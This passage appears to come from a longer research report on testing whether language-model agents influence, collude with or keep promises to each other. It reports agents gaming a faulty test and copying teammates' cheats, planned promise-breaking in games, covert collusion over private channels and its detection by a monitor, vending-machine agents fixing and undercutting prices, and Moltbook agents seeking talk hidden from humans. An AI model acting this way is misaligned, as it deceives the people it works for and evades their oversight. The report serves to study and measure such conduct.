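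In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) applied such tests to debates in which three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. Their control group took the same number of turns without seeing anyone else's answers. This control is needed because a model sometimes changes its answer on a second turn without any outside influence.

The researchers split up the messages to find out which part had the effect. Seeing only another agent's answer multiplied the odds that the receiver would choose it over its own earlier answer by about 1.8. Seeing the reasoning with the answer line removed multiplied those odds by about 3.7. The researchers also swapped the labels on two messages, so that a receiver read another agent's text as its own earlier opinion. This multiplied the odds of the receiver favoring that text by 2.1 to 3.7, depending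 on the model. A test that replaces messages should therefore leave the sender's name unchanged, because otherwise it mixes the effect of the name with the effect of the text.

Batra and colleagues also made agents answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. For one model, 65.4% of the agents that changed their answer during a debate already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% in the control group. The other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. So the southern agent may write its reasons for ordering from B after the message has already determined its choice, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention the northern agent does not rule out that agent's influence.

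### How cheating spreads between agents

Investigators often can't rerun an incident, so they have to compare agents that saw a message with agents that didn't. But the two groups may have differed from the start. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents found cheating tips on an improvised message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that found it might therefore have cheated without it.

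Random assignment removes this problem. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems. One of the tests that checked their code was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any task they could not complete properly. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated. In many of the experiments, the agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, and Vaid controlled what was in it.

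The first result shows how easily another cause can be mistaken for influence between agents. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, while 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when teams worked without it, only 4 of 68 agents did.

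Teammates' work had a large effect of its own. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed what surrounded it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. This suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission, but 68% is still high. The cheat also showed them working code, which no honest solution did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway.

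When the cheater posted a message recommending its approach, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it posted nothing. The agents were copying the code and would have done so without the recommendation. A warning from an honest agent cut the number who cheated to 18. Readers would probably not guess these effects from the transcript, where the recommendation appears to recruit the others.

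Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence than the planted records, because after the first round nobody assigned the cheating neighbours at random. Some agents also cheated before any neighbour had. In a follow-up experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to make 14% of agents cheat, which may be one reason.

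In these experiments, the agents responded to each other's messages, but there is little evidence that they shared a plan. Each agent worked on its own copy of the problem and gained nothing when the others cheated.

### Copies that agree without talking

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often copies of one model make the same choice. They gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, and compared pairs of answers. One group only had to give a valid answer, a second was rewarded for matching a partner they could not contact, and a third was rewarded for differing.

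When players were rewarded for matching, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. When players were rewarded for differing, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Copies also matched more often than people when there was no reward. The reward for matching raised the copies' rate further, so some of their agreement came from working out what a partner would choose. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such agreement to *focal points*, options that stand out enough for each side to expect the other to pick them.

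Similarity helps less when a task needs copies to do different things. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that pairs of copies with no contact often did better than a standard game-theoretic baseline in games where they had to match, but some models did worse than the baseline where they had to differ. Teams were much less reliable than pairs. The northern and southern agents are therefore more likely to both order from B without communicating than to take turns without communicating, so consistent turn-taking is better evidence that they communicated.

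Replacing one of the copies with a different model is a partial check. Ballestero and colleagues found that mixed pairs matched less often under all three reward schemes, but this might also be because a different model follows the northern agent's messages less well. To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would have to run both kinds of pair with and without messages.

When copies of a model debate, both their similarity and their influence on each other can lead them to agree. Batra and colleagues calculated how many independent voters three agents are equivalent to, using the formula 3 / (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents being right. Three agents that are always right or wrong together count as one. On questions where the copies at first disagreed, three copies counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate. Copies that spent those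 rounds thinking alone counted as 1.70 to 2.10, so some of their dependence didn't come from exchanging messages. According to *Debate or Vote* (2025), most of the improvement usually credited to debate comes from taking a majority vote, which needs no discussion.

Researchers can predict how often agents would appear to coordinate just because they are similar, then check whether it happens more often than that. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave copies of a model a quiz for which each had only some of the answers. The copies could all write on a shared wiki, but the rules forbade sharing answers, and a copy could find a page only by guessing its exact title. Copies often guessed the same title, so they found each other's answers. The researchers used the behaviour of pairs to predict how often this would happen in groups of up to 16, assuming that copies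 act independently. Their predictions were typically off by about 2 percentage points.

In groups of 32 or more, four of the five models passed on answers more often than predicted. For one of them, the researchers traced the excess to the influence of what other copies had written. When they showed copies playing in pairs a page that many copies had written on in a 64-copy game, the share that posted an answer of their own rose from 20% to 63%.

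### Can a group coordinate with no messages at all?

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested agents that couldn't message each other. Ten agents each named a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know how many others there were or what those others had guessed. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

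Ten identical agents usually can't win this game. If the target is 173 and all ten search by halving the range, they eventually all say 17, for a total of 170, and then all say 18, for a total of 180. To reach 173, some must say 17 while others say 18.

Riedl looked for signs that the agents had taken up different roles. The main idea is *synergy*, which is information that two sources provide together but neither provides alone. If two people each toss a coin, you can't tell whether the coins match until you know both results, and knowing just one doesn't help. One test splits the information that two agents' current guesses provide about their next guesses into four parts: what only the first agent's guess provides, what only the second's provides, what either guess provides on its own, and the synergy.

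Another test concerns the whole group. Call the group's current error V and agent *k*'s current guess Xₖ, and write I for mutual information:

S = I(V; next V) − Σ I(Xₖ; next V)

A positive S means the group's error predicts its own next value better than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. When several agents share information, the test subtracts it once for each of them, so it can miss real synergy.

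Estimates like these tend to be above zero even for random data when a game lasts only a few rounds. Riedl therefore compared them with scores from shuffled versions of the same games. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which leaves the group's total unchanged but destroys any lasting roles. The other rearranges guesses in time, which keeps short stretches of behaviour but breaks the longer-run alignment between agents.

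The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 600 groups. In a third of the groups, agents received only the rules. In another third, each agent also received an invented personality. In the last third, agents received the rules, a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might guess. On the pairwise test, 32% of groups showed significant synergy. On the whole-group test, only about 3.5% did, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although the combined result across groups was highly significant. In the groups told to think about others, but not in the rest, any three agents' guesses tended to predict the group's next error. But the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups hit the target.

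The strength of this evidence depends on the baseline. In a stricter version, Riedl sorted the guesses more finely and subtracted what simulated agents would do if each halved its range. Only the groups told to think about others still showed pairwise synergy (p = 0.025). When Riedl instead removed a straight-line trend over time, the result reversed, and those groups were the only ones that failed the test (p = 0.991). Riedl attributes the reversal to sparse data and prefers the first baseline because it removes what agents would do by following the feedback independently. That is reasonable, but a finding this sensitive to the baseline needs to be repeated on other tasks. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) nevertheless recommends this kind of test to anyone claiming that a group of agents is more than the sum of its parts.

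The only connection between these agents was that each one's guess affected the feedback they all received. They exchanged no messages, but agents that do usually have connections like this too, such as market prices.

Shuffling would also work on the retailer's order logs. Suppose the two agents' orders match on 75 days in 100. An investigator then pairs each of the northern agent's orders with the southern agent's order from some other day, and the matches fall to 64 in 100. Something particular to each day must link the orders. If the investigator shuffles only among days with the same prices and the gap remains, the price list doesn't explain it. The cause could still be the messages or a stock warning that both agents saw. To find out which, the investigator has to rerun some of those days with the messages replaced.

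## Do agents carry out the plans they announce?

A test of *follow-through* compares what agents said they would do with what they then did. Rerunning an exchange with a different message shows whether the southern agent responded to what it read, but not whether the northern agent carried out its own part of the plan. If the northern agent writes "let us both order from supplier B" and then orders from A, it may have influenced its partner without joining the plan.

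### Building a follow-through test

The first step is to record which agent promised what, by when, and on what condition. "Let us both order from supplier B" is only a proposal until the southern agent accepts it, and "I'll use B if the price holds" doesn't commit the agent on a day when the price rises.

The investigator then decides, before looking at the log, which entries would fulfil the commitment. Someone who has already seen a small order from B on Thursday may be tempted to count it towards a promise to place a large one on Tuesday. The agents' descriptions of their actions aren't a safe guide either. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), language models exchange apologies and promises during a repeated game in which option B is cooperation and option A is defection. In one trial, Claude described both players choosing A as cooperation. An investigator who took the definition from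 that message would have counted defection as keeping a promise.

Each agent needs its own score, because one partner can break a joint plan while the other follows it. In another trial of the same game, Claude proposed that both players choose B, then chose A while its opponent chose B. In a third trial, Mistral proposed cooperation and both players defected. Neither pair cooperated, but Claude's opponent followed the plan.

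The last step is to compare these runs with runs that lacked the exchange. Suppose the northern agent promises to order from B on 50 days and does so on 45. If it orders from B on 80% of days anyway, it would have placed about 40 of those orders without the promise. It may also make promises mainly on days when it was already going to use B, so the investigator should rerun those same days with the same prices and stock but without the conversation. The most informative days are those when A is cheaper. If the agent orders from B on 2 of 20 such days without the exchange and on 14 of 20 with it, the exchange affected where it ordered.

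### Promises in games

In a game, researchers set the payoffs, so they know what an agent gains by breaking a promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six games, each played once. In one, the diner's dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, and each diner chooses a cheap or an expensive dish. In another, each agent can catch up to five fish, but if the total exceeds three per agent, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. The researchers told each model what it and the others had announced, then asked what it would do. On average, models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases.

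The models had not made these promises themselves, so their record is not as poor as it sounds. The researchers assigned every possible announcement in turn, including foolish ones, and told the model in the prompt to maximise its own outcome.

The figure should also be compared with a baseline. A model that ignored its assigned announcement would still match it by chance half the time in the three games with two options and one time in six in the three games with six options, so it would break 66.7% of its promises on average. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7% with three, four and five players, as we would expect if the announcement had no effect. The average model's rate was ten percentage points below this baseline, and the smaller of two Qwen3 models was far below it, at 29.4%. For most of these models, then, an announcement placed in the prompt had only a weak effect on what they did.

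Most models seldom acknowledged that they were breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues had another model rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises for such acknowledgment, and they interpret the low scores as a sign that the models were pursuing payoffs without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving. This is weak evidence, since the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, and models that had announced a plan without promising to follow it had little reason to discuss departing from it. Some departures were also generous. In the fishing game, models often caught fewer fish than they had announced when this saved the lake.

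In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models make their own promises. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, and chose its action after seeing all the announcements. The researchers counted a broken promise as planned if the agent's private plan named a different action from the one it announced.

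When all agents in a group were the same model, how often they kept their promises depended heavily on the game. Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.6% of its promises in a game where agents decide whether to visit a bar that is fun only when fewer than half of them go, but 10.2% in the fishing game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all its promises in a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, but broke 61.9% in the volunteer's dilemma, where one agent must bear a cost to spare the rest a larger one.

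In the games with the most broken promises, agents had planned more than 90% of the breaches in advance. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer's dilemma, where it had planned only 4.5% of its breaches. But Shi and colleagues point out that a private plan is still text that the model generates. The procedure also asked each agent to state its intended action and its planned announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

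Agents can break their promises and still cooperate. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke their promises in more than 96% of cases. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 points each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 points each, close to the 3 that each diner gets when everyone orders the cheap dish. They cooperated, but hardly because they believed each other's announcements. Runs without announcements would show whether Llama tends to order the cheap dish anyway.

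Follow-through also changed as the agents played more rounds. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke all of its promises in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 went from breaking 10% of its promises to breaking more than 30%. Testing either model for only one round would have given the wrong impression of its follow-through.

When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. If the retailer's two agents run on models from different companies, an agreement may therefore constrain only one of them, even if both state it in identical words.

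### Colosseum's tasks and measures

In these games, an agent promises a single move from a short list. Nakamura and colleagues built Colosseum to study collusion in tasks closer to office work, where agents can make more complicated plans. The agents exchange messages for several rounds and then act by calling tools, so the researchers get a transcript and a separate action log.

There are three tasks, and in each the whole team is supposed to maximise one shared score:

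- In the hospital task, an agent runs each department and schedules patients for treatment, while another agent, the provisioner, moves supplies around. A patient who completes every step earns the team 1,000 points minus the hours taken. Each time a department lacks the supplies for a scheduled step, the team loses 300.
- In the software task, agents act for engineers who can each claim one ticket (a small job such as testing or writing documentation). The team gains from finished tickets, especially urgent ones, and loses when an agent takes work that doesn't suit its skills or when two agents claim the same ticket.
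- In the meeting task, agents choose time slots so that as many people as possible can attend.

Because the researchers wrote the scoring rules, they can calculate how much better the agents could have done. *Overall regret* is the gap between the best possible team score and the score the team achieved. An individual agent's regret is the most extra reward it could have received by choosing differently while the other agents' choices stayed the same.

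*Coalition advantage* compares the regret of agents suspected of colluding with that of the others:

advantage = average regret of the others − average regret of the coalition

Suppose two agents form a coalition in the software task. The first receives 6 points for its ticket but could have received 7 for another, so its regret is 1. Its partner's regret is also 1. The other two agents have regrets of 3 and 5, for an average of 4. The coalition's advantage is 4 − 1 = 3.

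A pair can have an advantage above zero without colluding, because it may have had easier choices or acted before the others. The researchers therefore need to compare its advantage with runs in which the same pair had no way to collude. The measure would also miss a coalition that gives up its own reward to harm the team. Nakamura and colleagues tested such coalitions in the hospital task, and overall regret is a better way to detect them.

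The researchers had GPT-5.4 rate the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5 under three sets of instructions, then averaged the results. They compared its ratings with those of three people who each rated 36 transcripts. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human consensus about as well as one person agreed with the other two, although 36 transcripts are too few to rule out a moderate difference. This supports using GPT-5.4 to rate conversations, but neither it nor the human raters measured what the agents went on to do.

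### What 19 models did with a private channel

In the main experiment's control runs, all the agents shared one public channel. In the *unprompted* runs, the researchers also gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without hinting that they should collude. In the *prompted* runs, the pair also received a *brief*, a private instruction to maximise their joint reward. The table shows how many of the 19 models scored higher than in the control runs.

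| | Any rise in coalition advantage | Rise of 1 or more in judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 | 2 |
| Private channel and brief | 15 | 15 |

The 11 models in the first row are weaker evidence than they look, because any rise above zero counts. If the private channel had no effect, each model would have about an even chance of scoring higher, and at least 11 of 19 would do so about a third of the time. At least 15 would do so only about once in 100 times, so luck is a poor explanation for the models with a brief.

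The paper's appendix tests the unprompted result properly by comparing the same versions of the task with and without the private channel. Advantage rose by 0.31 on average (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the channel may have had no effect on advantage. The judge score rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71).

These tests change the interpretation. In the main text, Nakamura and colleagues treat the contrast between 11 models and 2 as a sign of hidden collusion (action without talk). In the appendix, they describe the unprompted behaviour as mainly attempted collusion, with suspicious messages but no reliable gain. The appendix's interpretation is more convincing because the table uses a much lower threshold for actions than for words.

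Even the rise in suspicious messages may be partly an artefact. Under two of its three sets of instructions, the judge checks whether agents tried to influence others on a different channel. That was hardly possible in the control runs, which had only one channel, so adding a second could raise the score by itself. The paper's example of an unprompted message comes from a classroom task. One agent privately tells another that it will copy a poster and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!", which a good teammate might also write. When given a brief, an agent instead proposes nudging the others towards the heavy poster work while it plays a prank on the teacher.

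The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from that of secrecy. A test could give the pair the same extra channel but let everyone read it. If the judge score and the advantage rose just as much, secrecy would not be the cause.

Some models may still act differently when they have a private channel. The researchers extended the test of GPT-4.1-mini from 10 versions of the task to 50, and its advantage rose by 2.18 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30). They call this result exploratory because they chose the model for its large effect in the first test. The 50 versions probably include the original 10, which would also have pushed the estimate up.

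The evidence for genuine coordination is stronger when agents are given a brief. In 40 pairs of runs with GPT-5.4-mini, the researchers compared colluding agents with and without a monitor that read the private channel and reported any plotting it found there on the public channel. The coalition's advantage was 3.80 without the monitor and 0.42 with it. The private messages probably helped the colluding pair, although the monitor's reports may also have changed what the other agents did.

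Across the 19 models, judge scores and advantage were weakly and negatively correlated (−0.24 without a brief and −0.14 with one), but neither correlation differs significantly from zero. We therefore can't assume that a model whose messages look more collusive gains more from colluding, but 19 models are too few to show that words and actions are unrelated.

Comparing models also doesn't test follow-through, meaning whether a particular pair did what it had planned in that run. In one private exchange, an agent called Afton proposes taking the triage ticket and leaving the documentation ticket to its partner, Sheri. An investigator could check which tickets they then claimed. Coalition advantage doesn't record this, and the pair could gain an advantage even if they claimed two quite different tickets.

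### Why a plan may come to nothing

Nakamura and colleagues also call attempted collusion "collusion on paper". The phrase suggests pretence, but the agents may have sincerely tried and failed, like the ones whose orders B's website rejected.

In the software task, two agents running on the Kimi-K2-Instruct model had a brief and tried to collude, but failed. Other agents might have claimed the best tickets before the pair could act, so the researchers let the pair go first. Their results barely improved, and they passed up better tickets that were available. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the agents were unable to coordinate. Their control makes turn order an unlikely explanation, but the agents could also have passed up those tickets because they had forgotten the plan or never meant to carry it out.

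In the hospital task, by contrast, some coalitions lacked the power to carry out their plans. The researchers told coalitions to favour themselves while keeping the team's score intact. Coalitions of departments had regrets of 0.2 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coalitions with much the same goal did far better when they included the provisioner, which controls the supplies everyone needs, and their regrets were generally below 0.1.

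Some promises are impossible to keep from the moment an agent makes them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) separates these from promises that an agent could have kept but broke. For example, an agent might write "I'll check B's price again tomorrow" when nothing will start it running tomorrow and it has no memory that lasts overnight. The failure shows that the agent misjudged its own abilities, but gives little evidence about whether it would have kept a promise within its power.

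Forgetting is harder to spot. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on running businesses, counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. An investigator could likewise count a promise as knowingly broken only if the promise was still in the agent's context when it acted.

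Different control runs can separate these causes. Suppose the northern agent promised to order from B but the log shows no such order:

| Possible cause | What to change in the rerun | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The order was impossible | Tell the agent directly to order from B | It tries and fails |
| The agents' plans didn't fit together | Give both agents a written plan saying who orders what | They carry it out |
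| The agent forgot | Show it the agreement again just before it orders | It orders from B |
| A better offer came along | Restore the prices from when it made the promise | It orders from B |

Pretence becomes a much better explanation if the agent still orders from A when it can order from B, has a clear plan and a recent reminder of it, and faces the original prices. But the agent may have dropped the plan because its partner did, so the investigator should also run a version in which the partner is certain to carry out its part.

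Reminding an agent of an agreement can give a misleading result, because the agent may obey the reminder as a new instruction. To check for this, the investigator can show the agent an agreement it never made. If the agent carries out the false agreement just as readily, its response to the real one is little evidence of commitment.

### Price agreements between vending machines

Andon Labs' simulations give agents a long time to keep or break their word. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on the money in its account at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. An agreement to keep prices up would help them all, but each could earn more by undercutting the rest.

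In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a pricing agreement with its rivals. According to Claude World, an unofficial summary, all three accepted prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3, and that Claude announced, "My pricing coordination worked!" A price that moves to a figure the agents had already agreed is good evidence of follow-through, though Claude's announcement is not. A fuller check would compare each machine's prices before and after the agreement, because a price rise at one machine doesn't show that the others kept to it.

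In a July 2026 run, by contrast, the competitors were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which each paid $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to take its rivals' customers.

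*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes what happened next. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation, but wrote that it would not report Sol because undercutting was competition, not fraud. It then lowered its price to $2.14. Sol, which had broken the agreement first, complained to the simulation's "management" and demanded a penalty for Opus. Management always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act, but it never acted.

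Sol failed the follow-through test, but this was not performed coordination, because the exchange influenced what the agents charged. A price of $2.14 makes most sense for a seller that expects its rivals to charge $2.15. Sol seems to have used the agreement to learn its rivals' price and then undercut it. Opus broke the agreement too, but only after Sol had, so counting broken promises without noting their order would hide this difference.

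The size of a breach also matters. When Sol and Opus both charged $2.14, a strict test would count their agreement as collapsed, even though customers paid only one cent less than the cartel price. To find out whether the emails kept prices high, Andon Labs could run the same competition with email switched off and compare the prices.

Counts of broken agreements also need to be compared with the number of agreements made. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports 11 broken truces for Opus 5, two for GPT and one for Kimi, but Opus 5 may also have made more truces. Andon Labs found that it proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. A model that makes 20 agreements and breaks 11 is more reliable than one that makes two and breaks both. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in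 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, but that count doesn't measure how long the members kept to the agreed prices.

Reasoning about collusion doesn't reliably predict it either. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards price-fixing anyway, according to TechRepublic. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. But Andon Labs ran Opus 5.5 against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, neither of which colluded, so Opus 5.5 may have had less incentive to collude than Opus 5 did. A tester could check this by giving Opus 5.5 the same rivals that Opus 5 had and the same offer of a $2.15 price floor.

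## Were the agents on Moltbook coordinating?

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities, except that only agents are supposed to write there and people are supposed to just watch. Within days, agents appeared to be founding religions, planning a strike and looking for a way to talk without humans listening.

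Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer and lets a language model use the owner's apps. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent registers with a single request to the site, and its owner confirms the registration by email and with a post on X. The agent then returns at set intervals (its "heartbeat"), downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The interval was about four hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February. A file called SOUL.md, which the owner can write, sets the agent's personality.

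### The posts that caused alarm

An agent called Eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, safe from "humans watching the feed". Another founded Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion whose first 64 members became prophets and could write scripture. A third, ClaudeAlliance, proposed that agents strike against the companies that sell access to AI models by switching to open-source models for 24 hours, provisionally on 1 March. By the time Scott Alexander described the plan in Astral Codex Ten, two other agents had offered to join.

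Some posts were openly hostile to people, and a few had very high scores. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that a post titled "NUCLEAR WAR" had 730,718 upvotes, although they counted only 27,269 agents on the site in its first nine days. Another agent had published code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system, so these scores don't show how many agents agreed.

The next three posts in the ranking, from the accounts SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, urged agents to awaken or seek autonomy. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that these three accounts and a fourth had written 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Someone was coordinating these accounts, but probably by running a script.

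### Who was posting?

The *provenance* of a message is its source, which may be the agent acting unprompted, the agent following instructions, or a human posting through the agent. On Moltbook, anyone who had an agent's key (the password its software uses) could post as that agent. In late January the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected. According to Li, the database exposed the keys of about 1.5 million agents, which belonged to roughly 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents per account.

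Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost the opposite. They counted 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, and 99.99% of these had just one agent. The two figures probably describe different groups, because a simple loop could register thousands of agents, and many of those may never have had a linked X account. The count doesn't rule out bot farms, although Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that there were none. One person can open many X accounts, and 71% of those they counted had a default picture and no bio. Zhang and colleagues found signs of shared control, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents.

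Li tried to separate human-driven posts from the rest by their timing. An agent that posts on its heartbeat should leave fairly even gaps between posts, whereas a person prompts an agent whenever they feel like it. Li measured this with the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give about 0.16. Gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 12, 0.5 and 7 hours have the same average but give about 1.2.

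Li's data covered 55,932 agents over two weeks, but only the 9,838 that had posted at least five times could be scored. Of these, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

But irregular timing is weak evidence of human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest agents were irregular, yet these agents acted in bursts too fast for a person to have typed. They counted both comments and posts, while Li counted only posts. The heartbeat also changed in the middle of Li's two weeks. If an agent posted at every check, with ten gaps of four hours followed by a hundred gaps of half an hour, it would have followed its schedule perfectly. Its score would still be 1.23, and Li's method would class it as human-influenced.

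### The shutdown as a natural experiment

To validate the method, Li looked at what happened after the security breach forced Moltbook offline on 31 January. When the site came back, every agent needed a new key, which its owner had to set up by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall (although Li gives the overall figure as 54.8% elsewhere). Li took this as confirmation that people were behind the agents with irregular timing.

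But all the agents needed their owners' help to return. An early return shows that the owner was paying attention, but an attentive owner may still let an agent write its own posts. Li also reports that the share of regular agents rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and explains the rise by saying that these agents resumed "before human operators re-engaged". The paper therefore supports the same method with two opposite accounts of which agents came back first.

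Li's dates are also inconsistent. Li describes a 44-hour shutdown but gives start and end times, on 31 January and 3 February, that are about 68 hours apart. A 44-hour shutdown would have ended on 2 February. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) recorded nearly 164,000 comments and replies on 2 February, so the site was probably running again that day. If so, Li's "first six hours" began about a day late.

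Li then searched for the first post on each of six viral topics and compared how common each topic was before and after the shutdown.

| Topic | Timing of the first author | Fall in the topic's share after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
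| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

None of the first authors was clearly regular, and Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". But only 15.3% of classified authors were regular, so four picked at random would include no regular ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

The falls are suggestive but could have other causes. The phrase "my human" fell more than most of the topics that Li attributes to people, even though Li traces the phrase to a suggestion in Moltbook's instructions. Tens of thousands of new agents also joined during the two weeks, which could have diluted any early topic. For a single agent, its owner's OpenClaw records would be better evidence, since they should show whether a scheduled check or a typed instruction came just before the post.

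### Screenshots of private conversations

The evidence of human involvement is stronger for some of the posts about private channels. On 31 January, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, checked the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to the accounts of people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that didn't exist on Moltbook. Alexander likewise found that Eudaemon_0's user had built the messaging app that Eudaemon_0 preferred.

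Stewart's check undermines the screenshots as evidence that agents had come to want privacy by themselves. Even as an advertisement, though, the post could still have led agents to use a private channel. The app existed, the agent was open about who had made it, and other agents could use it to talk privately whoever had thought of the post. To measure the post's effects, an investigator would need to know how many agents used the app and what they did differently afterwards.

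Alexander reports that Eudaemon_0 began to write constantly about ikhlas, an Islamic idea of sincerity. It seemed to have picked this up from AI-Noon, an agent whose owner used it for prayer reminders, and it mentioned a private conversation between them. Alexander guesses that the app kept AI-Noon's messages permanently in Eudaemon_0's prompt. If he is right, AI-Noon had a real and lasting influence on Eudaemon_0, though it lasted because of the app's design.

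### What the owners asked for

Even when an agent writes a post by itself, it may be doing what its owner asked. Alexander searched Twitter for the prompts owners had used and found only a few, including "go viral" and "post something provocative". He notes that this sample could be misleading, because owners who gave more specific orders may not admit it.

An experiment gives a better idea of how much control owners have. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, after Meta had bought the site in March. Five used the same model with different personality files, and their average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words. When the researchers changed only the model, the range was 92 to 216 words. They tested one agent per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance,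 and message length is a crude measure. But the agents also took on the roles in their files. The one designed to argue disagreed about three times as often as the one with the default file.

An owner who wants a prophet or a union organiser can therefore probably get one by describing it in the file. If that agent then calls a strike on its regular heartbeat, Li's timing test would class it as autonomous. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) finds that a concentrated group, rather than the whole population, turned news events into claims about agents as a group, so such posts may not represent the view of agents in general.

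### Did the agents influence each other?

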